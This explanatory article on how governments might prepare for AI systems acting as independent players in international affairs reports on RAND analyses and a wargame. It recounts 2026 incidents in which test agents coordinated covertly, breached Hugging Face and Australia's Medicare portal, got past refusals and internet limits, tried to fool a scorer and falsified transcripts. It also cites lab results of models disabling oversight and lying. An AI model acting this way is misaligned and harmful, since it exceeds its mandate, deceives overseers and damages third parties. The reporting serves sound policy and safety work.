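# Government preparedness for AI systems that act as independent players in international affairs

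## What would make an AI system a player in international affairs?

Government preparedness for AI systems that act as independent players is a branch of security planning for the possibility that an AI system acts across borders in ways that no government, company or person has chosen for it. Planners ask how a government would notice such a system, who would decide on a response, how the authorities could stop it and how the country would recover. The subject grew out of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks, and borrows from cybersecurity and crisis diplomacy. No known AI system has pursued political aims of its own, though in 2026 AI agents being tested entered company and government systems without permission.

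An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser, code or other software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes agents as doing this "with little to no human oversight". Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A player, or actor, in international affairs is a party whose own choices other parties must take into account. States are the main players, but armed groups, international organisations and large firms also qualify.

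### Three cases

Most AI in international affairs is a tool. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the example of the US military using Anthropic's model Claude to support its operations in Iran. The US government made the decision to act and bore the responsibility. *AI and International Security*, by Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues at OpenAI (2026), takes this view of the whole field and attributes the most significant changes to the ways AI strengthens or threatens the work of statecraft, such as deterrence.

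An agent deployed by a state or company can also exceed its instructions. In laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs". Some models disabled the simulated oversight and, when confronted, produced false statements about what they had done. The 2026 intrusions are also examples. Someone had started those agents and set them a task, so a government had someone to contact about them.

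An uncontrolled AI agent, which many sources call a "rogue AI", acts outside the control of any person, company or state. A government dealing with one therefore has nobody in charge of it to contact. The clearest example so far comes from an exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario in which participants played the US president's most senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by such agents.

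An AI agent following a state's orders, one exceeding them and one outside anyone's control can all look the same at first on the victim's network. A government that mistakes an uncontrolled agent for a rival's weapon may retaliate against a state that did nothing, while one that makes the opposite mistake leaves the responsible state unpunished. The same agent might also move between these categories, starting as a state's tool, then exceeding its orders and ending up on servers that its operators cannot reach.

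### RAND's five problems

The claim that an AI system could itself be a player appears in its plainest form in work from RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd set it out there in a paper of February 2025, and Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, repeated it to a US Senate subcommittee that March. He asked what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human ones. AGI, he told the senators, presents five problems:

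1. **Wonder weapons.** Whoever gets there first might gain a sudden, decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack so effective that the enemy cannot strike back in kind.
2. **Systemic shifts.** Armed forces that adopt AGI at scale could upset existing military balances, for instance between forces that hide and forces that search. Mitre points out that in military history adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it.
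3. **Empowered nonexperts.** An AI system could coach people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons, including malware.
4. **Artificial entities.** An AGI might show enough autonomy to count as "an independent actor on the global stage".
5. **Instability.** States and companies racing for AGI could stumble into conflict because they misjudge what a rival has or is about to have.

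People still make the decisions in all of these except artificial entities. In that case, Mitre imagines a system with advanced programming skills that escapes its developers' confinement and operates across the internet. It might be misaligned, meaning its behaviour conflicts with the intentions of the people who built or run it. In the extreme, its objective would give it a reason to resist shutdown. Mitre calls the emergence of AGI plausible, but he does not estimate how likely this scenario is or offer a test of how much autonomy is enough.

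In the RAND paper *AI and Geopolitics*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) had already written that AI "could become an actor, not just a factor", with motives unlike those of governments and companies. They drew on discussions with technologists, policymakers and scholars, to whom they presented four scenarios. In each scenario, people controlled AI development, whether through American companies, the US government, Chinese organisations or an international consortium. The claim that AI could become an actor was therefore based on expert judgement, not on a worked scenario.

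Mitre has also warned that progress on one of the five problems can worsen another, according to NSI's summary of his argument, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, a government that rushes AI systems into its armed forces to avoid losing from a systemic shift would also give those systems more of the access that an artificial entity would need.

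### The "country of geniuses"

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compares advanced AI to a whole state. He asks the reader to imagine advising a major power on national security when, in about 2027, a new country of 50 million people appears. All of them are far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, and they think ten times as fast as people elsewhere. The comparison rests on a projection that the computing power used to train one such model could afterwards run millions of copies of it, working separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

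Amodei's adviser has five worries: the new country's own intentions, terrorists using it, a dictator or company using it to seize power, economic disruption, and the side effects of very fast change. Only the first treats the AI system as a player. Amodei writes that if the country simply follows instructions, it is a country of mercenaries, and the danger comes from whoever hires them. He thinks a competent official would probably call this the most serious national security threat in a century, "possibly ever". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *Fortune* that he did not name the earlier threat.

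Comparing an AI system to a state conveys its scale, speed and coordination, and prompts planners to ask about its goals and capabilities. The comparison fits less well with the criteria for statehood in the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which are a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) says an AI system would need data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power to operate on a global scale. An AI system has no territory of its own, and all of these are in some state's territory. Segal estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, and China had 15 per cent. This gives the two governments unusual leverage over an AI system, provided it has not spread beyond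 their reach.

An AI system's population also differs from a state's citizens, who disagree, defect and grow old. Copies of one model may share the same flaw, and their number depends on the available hardware, although Amodei allows for groups of copies with different specialities. No government recognises an AI system as a state, and nobody could receive an ambassador on its behalf. Whether the law should give such systems any standing is a separate dispute.

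An AI system's interests are the hardest part for a planner to assess. Governments can partly read a rival's interests from its geography, trade and past conduct. Amodei concedes that the AI "geniuses" he describes might be anything from wholly obedient to "strange and alien in their motivations". He also rejects the assumption that an AI system must pursue one coherent goal, because models pick up a wide range of humanlike personas from their training text. If he is right, an analyst cannot predict what a system will do by asking what would serve its interests. An uncontrolled agent would probably resemble a stateless network running on other people's machines more than a new country.

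### What a player would need

Even without statehood, an AI system would in practice become a party that governments must deal with if it could keep operating when people tried to stop it, command resources, affect states, and pursue goals that no principal had set. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for.

Persistence means that an AI system can survive shutdown, for example by copying itself to new machines. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that models could not reliably complete key steps in doing this, such as passing the identity checks of cloud computing providers. In one laboratory study, though, a model copied to new servers the code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that researchers had presented as its own. The replication scores that Bengio and colleagues chart come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which later models have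 long overtaken, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

Resources include computing power, money, accounts and credentials. The people who deploy an agent may give it these, so it need not steal them. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) predicts that economic and strategic pressure will give AI systems more access and authority. It warns of a "state of vulnerability" in which systems already have, or could get, enough access to cause a disaster, and misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could trigger one.

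An AI system's power to affect states depends on where it runs. Bengio and colleagues single out energy grids, financial systems and cloud platforms as critical settings. A customer service chatbot has far fewer opportunities to affect states. Amodei argues that software could act in the physical world without a body, because it could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars and because people already do plenty of work for others they have never met.

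Small examples of AI systems pursuing goals that no principal set are easy to produce. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that spot rather than the coin, though nobody had given it that goal. Developers can also specify a goal badly, so that a system scores well without doing what they meant. A person might also deliberately direct a system to undermine human control. Such a system has a principal at the start, who may later lose control of it.

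An AI system can meet these conditions to different degrees. An agent that breaks into a ministry's network and runs for an hour until its developer stops it has affected a state, but it has not lasted or acquired resources of its own.

### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". An uncontrolled AI agent that an administrator can shut down in a minute therefore does not meet the definition. Their definition concerns active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight. In passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that human control erodes.

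Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, quote a broader definition from a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which includes any system operating beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. A deployed agent that merely exceeds its instructions would count under the bill but usually not for Bengio and colleagues. An official using the bill's wording would have to raise the alarm far more often.

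Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees. A *deviation* does some harm but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control ends in human extinction. Government preparation can help most with bounded loss of control, because operators can usually handle a deviation themselves and recovery from extinction is impossible.

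Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some of those cited by Bengio and colleagues find extinction plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

### Objections

Describing an AI system as a player with aims does not require assuming that it is conscious. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant abilities purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, so a government can ask whether a system hides its actions and resists shutdown without settling the question of consciousness. Sceptics doubt that software could develop harmful aims at all. Amodei illustrates their case with a robot vacuum cleaner, which nobody fears will turn murderous because it has nowhere to get such an impulse from. He replies that developers have already seen deception, blackmail and cheating in AI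 systems, and that training one is closer to growing something than to building it. Some of this evidence comes from his own company, but Bengio and colleagues cite similar laboratory results from other researchers.

The objection still matters in practice. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against human efforts to stop it, from accidental loss of control, in which, for example, many automated systems interact too fast for people to intervene. He recommends a planned series of escalating measures for the adversarial kind and automatic circuit breakers for the accidental kind. Officials who treat every malfunction as deliberate resistance would escalate when a circuit breaker would have been enough.

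Another objection is that the companies are the real new players. Bremmer (2021), in *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, argued that large technology companies "are themselves geopolitical actors" that exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space, and he called the resulting order technopolar. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* answered "Not really" in its headline, and Bremmer granted that the companies face limits on their power. Governments have also pushed back. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) describes state programmes for "digital sovereignty" as a response to such claims. By 2025, in a piece for GZERO Media, Bremmer had moved on to what he called a fusion of technological and state power.

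Segal applies the argument to frontier developers. Private AI investment in the United States exceeded 109 billion dollars in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was roughly 3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Frontier developers could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. They can also defy strong states, but only up to a point, as when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

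For now, Bremmer's candidates, the companies, have a much stronger claim than AI systems. Companies own assets, bargain with governments and refuse some of their demands, and no AI system is known to do these things on its own behalf. But that dispute also shows how much leverage a government has over a firm, which has an address, directors and contracts to lose. This leverage is of little use once the company cannot stop its own system. Until then, preparing for an AI player means dealing with companies, especially because, as Segal observes, the laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do.

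### Preparedness

Preparedness is the ability, built before a crisis, to notice a threat, decide who acts, contain the harm and recover. These four tasks follow the sequence that computer security teams already use. Gruetzemacher lists its steps as detection, verification, response and recovery, and divides response into containment and removal of the threat. Mitre has urged the US government to plan in advance for contingencies such as loss of control.

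Noticing includes verification, which means working out whether a system is a rival's tool, a disobedient agent or an uncontrolled one. That sequence has no separate step for deciding. A firm that finds an intruder on its own network knows who is in charge, but when the machines belong to several companies in several countries, somebody has to settle who may order a shutdown and under what law. Containment stops a system from acting further or spreading to more machines. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies behind, so officials who lift the restrictions too early could have to start again. Recovery has to repair both the damage the AI system did and the damage done by stopping it, since cutting off networks or electricity would harm the people who depend on them.

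## What have AI agents already done to governments and across borders?

In 2026, AI agents broke into an Australian government portal, used several US government websites in ways nobody had asked for, filled a German wiki with messages to one another, and attacked a technology company. OpenAI had started most of these agents for its own training and testing. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's reviews, though victims, outside researchers and the Australian government have added to it.

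### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws. Each task names a software flaw that the agent must use to obtain a secret code. OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment with some safeguards off, to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another, because an agent that could not solve its task tended to look for a way to cheat.

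Similar behaviour had appeared in training two months earlier. On 8 May an agent that could not finish a spreadsheet task without the internet tried to get online by itself. Within a week other agents were leaving notes for one another in an internal software library, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this at about that time. On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the library. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' heavy use crashed the library on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, replaced it with a clean copy and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), described these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

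By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened on it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

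The agents divided up the work, though nobody had told them to organise. One agent with a large computing budget sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of them. The agents settled on signals for claiming a job, objecting to one or calling a halt. Some recruited volunteers for experiments that might help the other agents but put the volunteers' own test results at risk. The agents also clashed and duplicated one another's work.

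On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet and posted them to the board. The next day agents entered the company's systems, and in under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part to having administrator access across several groups of servers. More than 90 per cent of the agents then active on the board joined in. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

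OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted information about the test's automatic scorer so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret codes, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had got them. It did not, so an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting its secret code, and the attack was unnecessary even as a way of cheating.

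Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, with help from its own AI-based monitoring. On 16 July, the company announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model the attacker had used or who was behind the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

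On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected its data, still unaware that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate a separate intrusion by agents into its internal systems, and staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. It had taken nine days from the break-in to discover its own role, and by then the attack was over. Most of the coordinating agents had stopped running early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended them, and Hugging Face had locked out the rest on 13 July.

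The agents ran their own code on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for several of its services. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site, but on 16 July it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers. OpenAI's later report confirms that agents took users' private files and placed some private data in public repositories. The agents also misused customer accounts at two other companies. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

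Both investigations have weaknesses. OpenAI was examining its own conduct. It also set the scope of the outside review, which left out the intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of these. The falsifications they caught were small tests, and they could not rule out subtler ones. The dates and the main sequence of events are better supported, since Hugging Face reconstructed them partly from its own records.

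### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had also been leaving messages on the public internet. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported on 4 September that they had found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune reported that when moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find.

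The posting stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The direct damage was slight, mostly unwanted pages and work for the moderators. But an American company's agents had used a foreign website for weeks, and outside researchers made this public.

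Within days, on 9 September, Nolan (2026) reported more cases in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. The same day Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the agents had engaged in a "more sprawling and significant campaign" than the company had disclosed. He also objected to OpenAI's reported restrictions on independent auditing. "Campaign" implies a common plan, and the evidence for one is good in the Hugging Face case but much weaker for the scattered website activity.

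### Australia's Medicare portal

The intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal happened before the attack on Hugging Face but came to light two months after it. Medicare is the country's public health insurance programme, and researchers use the portal to look up aggregate figures. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research spending on medicine. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare portal, got past its refusals and retrieved both public and non-public data on 18 June (between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia).

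According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, calling the impact "relatively minor". The incident matters more as a precedent, because it could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

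No Australian official noticed the intrusion at the time. OpenAI found it on about 11 August during a review of billions of past training and testing runs, which it had begun after the Hugging Face attack. It waited until 10 September to tell Australia, and did so by emailing a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws. That was 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

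The message moved slowly through the government. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw it about 36 hours later in a daily check of the mailbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and ordered a review.

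Fourteen weeks passed between the breach and the announcement. For nearly eight weeks, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then took just over four weeks to tell the Australian government, which knew for two weeks before the announcement.

Albanese also named three other sites that the agent might have contacted, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's. Marles described these contacts as "entirely normal", with access only to public information. He may be right about what the agent obtained, but his description is hard to reconcile with the later account that it tried and failed to get non-public data from the same institute.

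### United States government sites

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US federal websites over the summer while gathering information for their tasks. In one case agents collected freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. An SEC spokesperson said that "no nonpublic information was accessed", according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). OpenAI also found no sign that the agents had logged in to SEC accounts or changed any data, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*.

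Accounts of a second case differ. The Los Angeles Times wrote that agents had found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education but gathered only public information. Actualno's *OpenAI спря обучението на нови модели след серия от инциденти*, a Bulgarian report that relies on the German newspaper *Bild*, describes agents using publicly available credentials at the Census Bureau. The two accounts may describe the same event, and neither reports any loss of confidential data.

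The most serious allegation comes from Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems. It found that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had attempted a crude attack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. OpenAI has not confirmed that the agents were its own. Transluce also found uncontrolled activity involving the Justice and Commerce Departments and the governments of California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, but could not attribute all of it to OpenAI.

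OpenAI warned the federal agencies concerned. Within hours of the disclosure, it also said it had paused training its latest models. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that OpenAI did so because of a newer incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training got round limits on its internet access. If so, agents were still getting past OpenAI's controls two months after it began tightening them.

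### Other developers and a British government test

Other developers besides OpenAI have had such incidents. In late July Anthropic disclosed that two of its Claude models and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of the models published harmful code that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, and Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches. A flaw specific to OpenAI's models or test environment therefore cannot fully explain these incidents.

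Outside testers had the same trouble with OpenAI's models. In its account of third-party evaluations, OpenAI says that a configuration error at Irregular, a security firm that tests its models, gave agents internet access in exercises the firm had meant to keep offline.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left the agents' internet access on so that they could find their own tools and work in conditions close to those of a real attacker. It had also switched off the filters that normally block harmful cyber activity. In 122 runs between 25 and 28 July, the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs, or about one run in 12.

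That figure is more useful than a single dramatic incident because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. It is weak evidence of what happens when ordinary customers use the same models, since the institute had deliberately removed safeguards. The British test also put a state body in the unfamiliar position of operating the agents that went too far, whereas Australia was the victim of somebody else's agent.

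The institute has also tested whether AI systems can copy themselves to new machines, or self-replicate. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the best models' success rate at about 60 per cent, up from about 5 per cent in 2023. The tests use simplified versions of the separate steps, and the institute thought a real attempt unlikely to succeed. That judgement may no longer hold, because the models it tested are older than those in the July 2026 attack. The attack did not show whether models can self-replicate. The agents stored files and ran code on other companies' machines, but the models stayed on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could stop them by ending the runs.

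### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an operation that it had detected that September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a small number of cases.

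Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People selected the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting credentials that did not work. The attribution rests on Anthropic's own analysis.

This operation was about as automated as the incidents of 2026, but it differed in purpose. The group used an AI agent to get information it wanted from those organisations. OpenAI did not want anything from Hugging Face or the Medicare portal, and it found out about both intrusions after they happened. An investigator who looked only at the degree of automation could easily put all three in the same category.

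### Tools, disobedient agents or something else?

The espionage campaign is a clear case of AI as a tool. Someone outside Anthropic directed the agent for their own ends, and a government that accepted the attribution knew whom to protest to.

The Medicare intrusion is a case of an agent exceeding its instructions. OpenAI had set a legitimate research task, and the agent broke into a portal to complete it. The SEC and wiki incidents belong in the same category, although nobody has published the tasks that led agents to the wiki. The breaches in tests by Anthropic, Irregular and the British institute also belong there, but in some of those tests people had left the connection open, by accident or on purpose. Part of what Transluce found cannot yet be categorized because nobody has established whose agents they were.

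The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. OpenAI was the agents' operator throughout, and once it understood what had happened, it stopped the test and shut down the unreleased research model that had driven most of the attack. Because it could still do so, this was not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. For nine days, however, OpenAI did not know that the attacking agents were its own. Hugging Face had nobody to call during that time, so its position was the same as if the agents had been uncontrolled.

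The agents had been trained to seek good test scores, but that doesn't fully explain their coordination. Some accepted a likely failure on their own tasks to produce information for the others, which no person had asked them to do. OpenAI attributes this to training in which models learn to work together through an official tool, a habit that then carried over to channels nobody had approved. This explanation is plausible, and it means that a large group of agents can acquire a shared aim that none of its operators chose, even if that aim is as petty as tricking a marking system. The agents treated the Medicare portal as a place that held an answer, and none of the published evidence points to an aim that concerned governments as such.

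OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew in other agents. It reports that models in the same test were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when given the instructions and software of its public products. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and suggests it might be the last.

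OpenAI's description fits the scale of the attack better than the behaviour behind it. No other known incident involved hundreds of cooperating agents, but the Medicare agent got past a refusal without any message board, and other developers' models have breached real organisations. Most of the 2026 cases involved agents in training or testing, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. The known danger to governments that year therefore came mostly from agents that developers were running in their own laboratories and that no customer had used.

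## Would officials recognise an AI attacker, and what would they do first?

In July 2026 Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose agents they were. No government is known to have faced the same uncertainty over an attack that killed people, so the evidence on what officials would do comes from exercises. In the most detailed, RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise of 2025, players wanted opposite responses depending on who they thought the attacker was, and they had no reliable way of finding out. The organisers told them who it was halfway through, so the exercise is better evidence of how officials would respond to an AI attacker than of whether they would recognise one.

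### How the exercise worked

RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and Smith and colleagues published the results that October. Players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. After an expert briefed them and answered questions, the players discussed courses of action that their fictional staffs had prepared and recommended one to the president. The scenario took place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like that of 2025.

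The first turn begins with a large attack on cyber-physical systems (machines or plants run by networked software). The attack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power supplies, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A fictional intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible.

The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are now acting by themselves, for example by taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown. The players reconsider their earlier advice and decide what to recommend next.

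The four groups had 50 players between them:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

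Only 17 of the 50 players had government experience relevant to the exercise, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth run. The third run had a single official among 11 analysts. RAND invited government players from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Its list of invitees does not mention the Department of Homeland Security, although players relied on that department's list of critical sectors when deciding which infrastructure to protect.

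### Why the attacker's identity decided the response

Attribution means establishing who or what carried out an attack, and on whose behalf. Players in all four runs spent part of the first turn on it, because their advice depended on the answer:

- **China.** Players regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
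- **Terrorists.** Players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- **An uncontrolled AI agent.** Players wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

The response to an attack by China and the response to an uncontrolled AI agent rule each other out. If the United States mobilised around Taiwan, Chinese officials would have little reason to help the Americans secure their networks, or to admit which of China's own networks the agent had reached. If China were the attacker, cooperating with it would be just as damaging, because American officials would be telling it which of their systems were failing.

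Smith and colleagues present this incompatibility as the players' own judgement, and the players may have overstated it. Even when they considered an uncontrolled agent, players worried that China or another state would exploit the crisis and asked for ways to deter that, so they wanted to deter China and cooperate with it at the same time. No run tested whether a government could do both, for instance by quietly putting forces on alert while talking to Beijing.

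In every run, the players wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and they said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. Officials in that position might act against a suspect before they had the evidence.

The players considered an uncontrolled AI agent as a suspect in the first turn. But the exercise was part of a series about AGI crises, so they had a reason to suspect one that officials facing a real attack would lack. The organisers told them the correct answer after a fictional week. In the real attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents were its own, and no Australian official noticed the intrusion into the Medicare portal until OpenAI wrote to tell them. Identifying the attacker within a week is therefore plausible when a developer finds its own agents in its records and comes forward,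 but it looks optimistic for agents that have no operator.

Officials who knew that an AI agent was responsible would also need to know who owned it and whether it had attacked intentionally or by accident. Players asked for ways to find out both. The scenario did not include an agent that a state had launched and then lost control of. That state would be to blame for the attack and also the most useful partner in stopping it, so neither mobilisation nor simple cooperation would be the right response.

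Officials can take too long to identify an attacker even when it is a state. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026), players in seven games faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited American anger about AI and led to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart, and the players struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond in time for the decision to be useful.

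### What the players found missing

Many players thought that existing capabilities would not be enough. They said an effective response might be nearly impossible if an uncontrolled agent had spread as far as it had in the second turn. Smith and colleagues listed the capabilities that players wanted and the plans they thought someone should write in advance.

| Type | What players wanted | Runs in which it came up |
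|---|---|---|
| Capability | Targeted shutdown of cyber-physical systems, in coordination with the companies that build and operate them | All four |
| Capability | Rapid analysis and attribution of AI-enabled attacks | All four |
| Capability | Options for deterring other states from exploiting the crisis | Not specified |
| Capability | Means of counterattacking an uncontrolled agent | All four |
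| Capability | Communications that the agent had not compromised | One |
| Capability | Backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care | All four |
| Capability | A private channel to China about uncontrolled agents | All four |
| Playbook | Messages to the public | Two |
| Playbook | Rapid international cooperation | All four |
| Playbook | Shutdown of vulnerable infrastructure without catastrophic harm to residents | Not specified |
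| Playbook | Continued AI research during a cyberattack, to develop AI-based defences | All four, from at least some players |
| Playbook | Rules of engagement for a new kind of attacker | Not specified |

The wishes that came up in every run deserve the most weight, because a group of current and former officials and a group of mostly junior analysts both expressed them.

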